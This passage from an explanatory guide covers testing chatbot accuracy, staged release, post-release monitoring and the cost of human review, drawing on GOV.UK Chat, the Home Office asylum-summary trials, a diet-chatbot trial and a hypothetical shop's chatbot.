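Only one in 1,000 of the shop's questions is about latex, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about three. Even if all three answers were right, the error rate on latex could still be as high as 63% (the 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such small samples). Staff therefore have to collect latex questions separately. At ten a day, collecting 3,000 real ones would take 300 days. Since the shop can't realistically show an error rate below 0.1% before release, a person should approve the chatbot's answers about latex.

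Accuracy on a common topic can also differ from the average. The government reports 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat across all topics. LITRG's own test suggested lower accuracy on tax questions, though LITRG accepts that its sample was much smaller. The two findings could both be right. For example, if a fifth of all questions were about tax and the chatbot got 70% of them right, it would average 90% overall by getting 95% of the other questions right.

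### Approval and staged release

A person who approves answers needs to see the evidence for them. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested an LLM that summarises interview transcripts, some more than 50 pages long. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, and some caseworkers said they saved little time for this reason, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

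Releasing a system in stages limits how many people an undiscovered error can reach. GOV.UK Chat is a well-documented example. The Government Digital Service describes the early stages in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) and gives the launch figures in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

| Stage | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three internal phases | Government staff | Not reported |
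| First outside test | About 12 | Not reported |
| Private pilot | 1,000 invited | Not reported |
| Pilot on the web | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| Four-week pilot in the app | 641 | 2,670 |
| Unadvertised launch in the app, from 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |
| Full launch in the app, 14 May 2026 | Anyone with the app | Not reported |

Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users at the full launch, and that they had to opt in to use the chatbot.

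Small early release stages can reveal only common errors. If the first 12 users had asked ten questions each and received no wrong answers, the error rate could still have been 2.5%. During the two public pilots, people tried 508 times to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, and its safeguards stopped every attempt. By the same arithmetic, about 0.6% of similar attempts could still succeed, and attackers can learn from failed attempts.

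The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. Its assessors reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app pilot. If the 90% comes from that sample, the margin of error is less than two percentage points either way. The chatbot answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9% got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12% got none.

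A pilot is a poor guide to live use if the organisation drops some of the checks afterwards. In the Home Office pilot, specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The quality of asylum decisions was similar with and without the tool, but caseworkers used only summaries that had passed this check. The Home Office began giving the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published that October, reports that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that spot checks found higher error rates than the pilot had. Open Rights Group campaigns against the use of AI in these decisions, but it drew on ministers' answers and official replies to information requests.

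The reliability of such a check depends on the number of summaries checked, not the percentage. If there were 10,000 summaries, checking 0.3% would mean checking 30, and even if none of those contained errors, the overall error rate could still be almost 10%.

The minister, Norris (2026), was asked in April how the department kept faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, and replied in *Asylum* that the tool was designed with a "human in the loop" and could not decide a claim. That protects applicants only if the caseworker also reads the transcript, because the caseworker can't tell from the summary alone what it has left out.

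### Checks after release

The shop can estimate its current error rate by checking a random sample of live answers. Staff should also check answers that customers complain about or that software flags, as the Government Digital Service does. They should count those separately, because such answers are more likely to be wrong and would make the overall rate look too high.

Suppose a chatbot gives about 10,000 answers a day, and staff check 100 of them at random and usually find about one error. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, they will probably notice within a day or two. A rise from 1% to 2% is harder to tell from chance and could take around ten days to confirm. In that time, the chatbot would give about 1,000 more wrong answers than usual.

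One error in a random sample of 100 represents roughly 100 wrong answers that day, so correcting only that one leaves most of the harm. If staff find that the chatbot gave a sale customer 30 days to return a shirt instead of 14, they should search its records for everyone else who asked about sale items. They can then tell those customers the right deadline or honour the 30 days. The shop therefore has to keep each question and answer, the passages the software retrieved, and the versions of the model and prompt. LITRG advises people to take screenshots of GOV.UK Chat's answers, so a user may have better evidence of what a chatbot said than an organisation that keeps no records.

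Developers should then fix the cause of the error. The Government Digital Service avoids fixes aimed at particular questions because its chatbot covers too many subjects for them to work. The shop can add each error it finds to its tests, but it also needs new questions each time it tests, because developers will tune the system to the questions they know.

Earlier test results may no longer hold after a change of model, prompt or data. A newer model may omit more than the old one, and a prompt change that corrects answers about refunds may make answers about delivery worse. If the shop extends its return period for sale items from 14 days to 21, some of the reference answers in its tests will also be wrong. The shop's contract with the supplier should require notice before the model changes, since otherwise the shop won't know when to test again.

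### Accurate text may not help anyone

A chatbot can pass all these tests and still not be worth using. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial, run in 2024, of a chatbot that read people's food diaries and reported how well they were keeping to their goals. In the trial, 26 people used a rule-based version, 27 used one in which a small LLM, Llama 3 8B, reworded the messages, and 28 had the reworded messages plus LLM-written counselling about problems such as eating under stress.

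In early tests, 20 people who compared the messages preferred about 65% of the reworded ones and found 72% of them more natural. In the trial, participants rarely reported hallucinations, but the LLM features brought no consistent improvement in diet, mood or use of the chatbot. People with counselling used the chatbot on more days than those with the rule-based version, but their chatbot also offered counselling every Friday. Two of the 33 comparisons between groups in the main results were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

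Some participants found the advice too general. One objected to a message that snacking "can be a way to fuel your body", which is true but of little use to someone trying to snack less. With 81 people, the trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and a larger model might have given better advice.

Braun's study of the energy company's email-sorting software, which didn't write any text, shows how easily an organisation can misjudge a benefit. In tests, the software correctly identified the topic of 90% of emails and the priority of 85%. Staff had eight weeks to get used to a new email program, then worked for ten days without the sorting features, ten with them and ten without them again.

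| Sorting features | Emails opened per day | Average time per email |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 486 | 3 min 19 s |
| On | 546 | 2 min 39 s |
| Off again | 677 | 2 min 25 s |

The study gives no clear evidence that the software's features saved time. Staff were faster with the software, but they became even faster after Braun switched it off, probably because they hurried when more emails arrived. Without that last period, the software would have seemed to save 40 seconds per email. Even so, 59% of the staff who answered a survey wanted to keep the version with the features.

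User surveys have the same weakness. In the GOV.UK Chat app pilot, 73% of people found the chatbot useful. That figure appears to come from 45 responses, which would give it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. It also doesn't show whether people went on to claim the right benefit or pay the right tax. The shop could give the chatbot to a random half of its customers and compare how many in each half return goods in time and how many have to contact staff again.

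### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation", its term for hallucination, as one of 12 risks in AI 600-1, its guide to the risks of generative AI. In *Confabulation and Hallucination Risk*, an article for compliance staff, Leung (2026) writes that NIST requires organisations to measure confabulation on tasks from their own field before release, set thresholds for whether to go ahead, and keep monitoring afterwards. But the guide is voluntary and lets organisations choose the thresholds, so a company could follow it and still set one too lenient for stating refund deadlines.

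In March 2026, NIST published another report, AI 800-4, on gaps in monitoring AI systems after release. A reference page titled *NIST AI 600-1* describes human factors as the biggest blind spot among the six kinds of monitoring it covers. That fits the Home Office case, where the main safeguard was a caseworker's reading, which nobody measured.

News organisations put more weight on human approval. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat generative AI output as unvetted source material, which a person must verify before publication. This suits a newsroom, where an editor would read the story anyway, but a chatbot's customers won't wait for an editor to check each answer. Journalists have also tested AI tools on the kind of material they work with. For Columbia Journalism Review's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism*, a team had four chatbots summarise transcripts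 and minutes from real local government meetings.

GOV.UK Chat's developers have followed most of the eight steps, including expert review, staged release and live monitoring. Lloyd (2026) says in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, that the government also uses independent evaluation. The shop should do the same, because developers have an interest in passing their own tests. The ODI, a British organisation that promotes the use of open data, has released a set of questions for testing how well chatbots answer citizens' queries. It too considers rigorous testing before use essential, and wants chatbots to admit that they can be wrong.

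An accuracy of 90% would break every limit in the shop's table. The launch may still have been reasonable, because many people would otherwise search 80,000 pages or ask a general chatbot, and the Government Digital Service reports that its own chatbot does better than widely used ones on such questions. But people can't judge from a single figure for all topics how far to trust an answer about a deadline or a tax bill. Separate figures by topic and by seriousness of error would be more useful.

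### Does checking cancel the savings?

Checking summaries can take as much time as they save. In the Home Office pilot, caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than those without, a saving of 32%, but this excludes the time specialists spent checking the summaries. Since 9% of the summaries were unusable, the average saving was about 21 minutes per summary produced. If a specialist took 21 minutes to compare each summary with its transcript, the tool would save no time overall.

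The shop has cheaper options than checking every answer. Suppose staff would take three minutes to write each of the 10,000 answers themselves, close to the times at Braun's company, and two minutes to check one from the chatbot. Also suppose they earn £18 an hour and find 85% of errors, and the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time on every subject. Each day, 500 answers are about refunds or latex. A wrong answer on those subjects costs customers £100 on average, and a wrong answer on any other subject costs them £1 on average.

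| Method | Staff hours a day | Cost of checking | Uncorrected errors | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | £0 | 100 | £595 |
| Full review | 333 | £6,000 | 15 | £89 |
| Review of the 500 high-risk answers | 17 | £300 | 96 | £170 |
| Random sample of 100, after sending | 3 | £60 | 99 | £590 |
| High-risk review plus a sample of 100 others | 20 | £360 | 95 | £169 |

Writing every answer by hand would take 500 hours. Reviewing every generated answer cancels two-thirds of the time saved, or all of it if each check takes three minutes. Reviewing only the high-risk answers and a sample keeps 96% of the saving. Full review costs £5,640 a day more than this and prevents a further £80 of harm. Sampling alone prevents almost no harm directly, but it is the cheapest way to notice that the error rate has changed.

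In general, checking an answer before it goes out is worth the cost if

error rate × share of errors that checkers find × harm per error > cost of one check

Here a check costs 60p, so checking an answer is worthwhile if an error would cause more than about £71 of harm. If the chatbot improved until only 0.1% of its answers were wrong, that threshold would rise to about £710, and the shop could stop reviewing most refund answers. A person should still approve the ten answers about latex, because an average in pounds is a poor measure of the harm from allergic reactions.

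Reviewing answers by risk also depends on recognising the risky ones. In a test, Braun's software found 88.5% of the emails staff had marked as high priority. If the shop's software did equally well, about 58 of the 500 high-risk answers would go out unchecked each day, adding roughly £49 to the harm. The shop could reduce the number missed by also sending doubtful cases to reviewers.

Even if the software recognised every refund question, review would not bring wrong refund answers within the shop's limit of 0.5 a day. There are about five a day, and reviewers who find 85% of them would miss 0.7. This is another reason to have code work out the deadlines.
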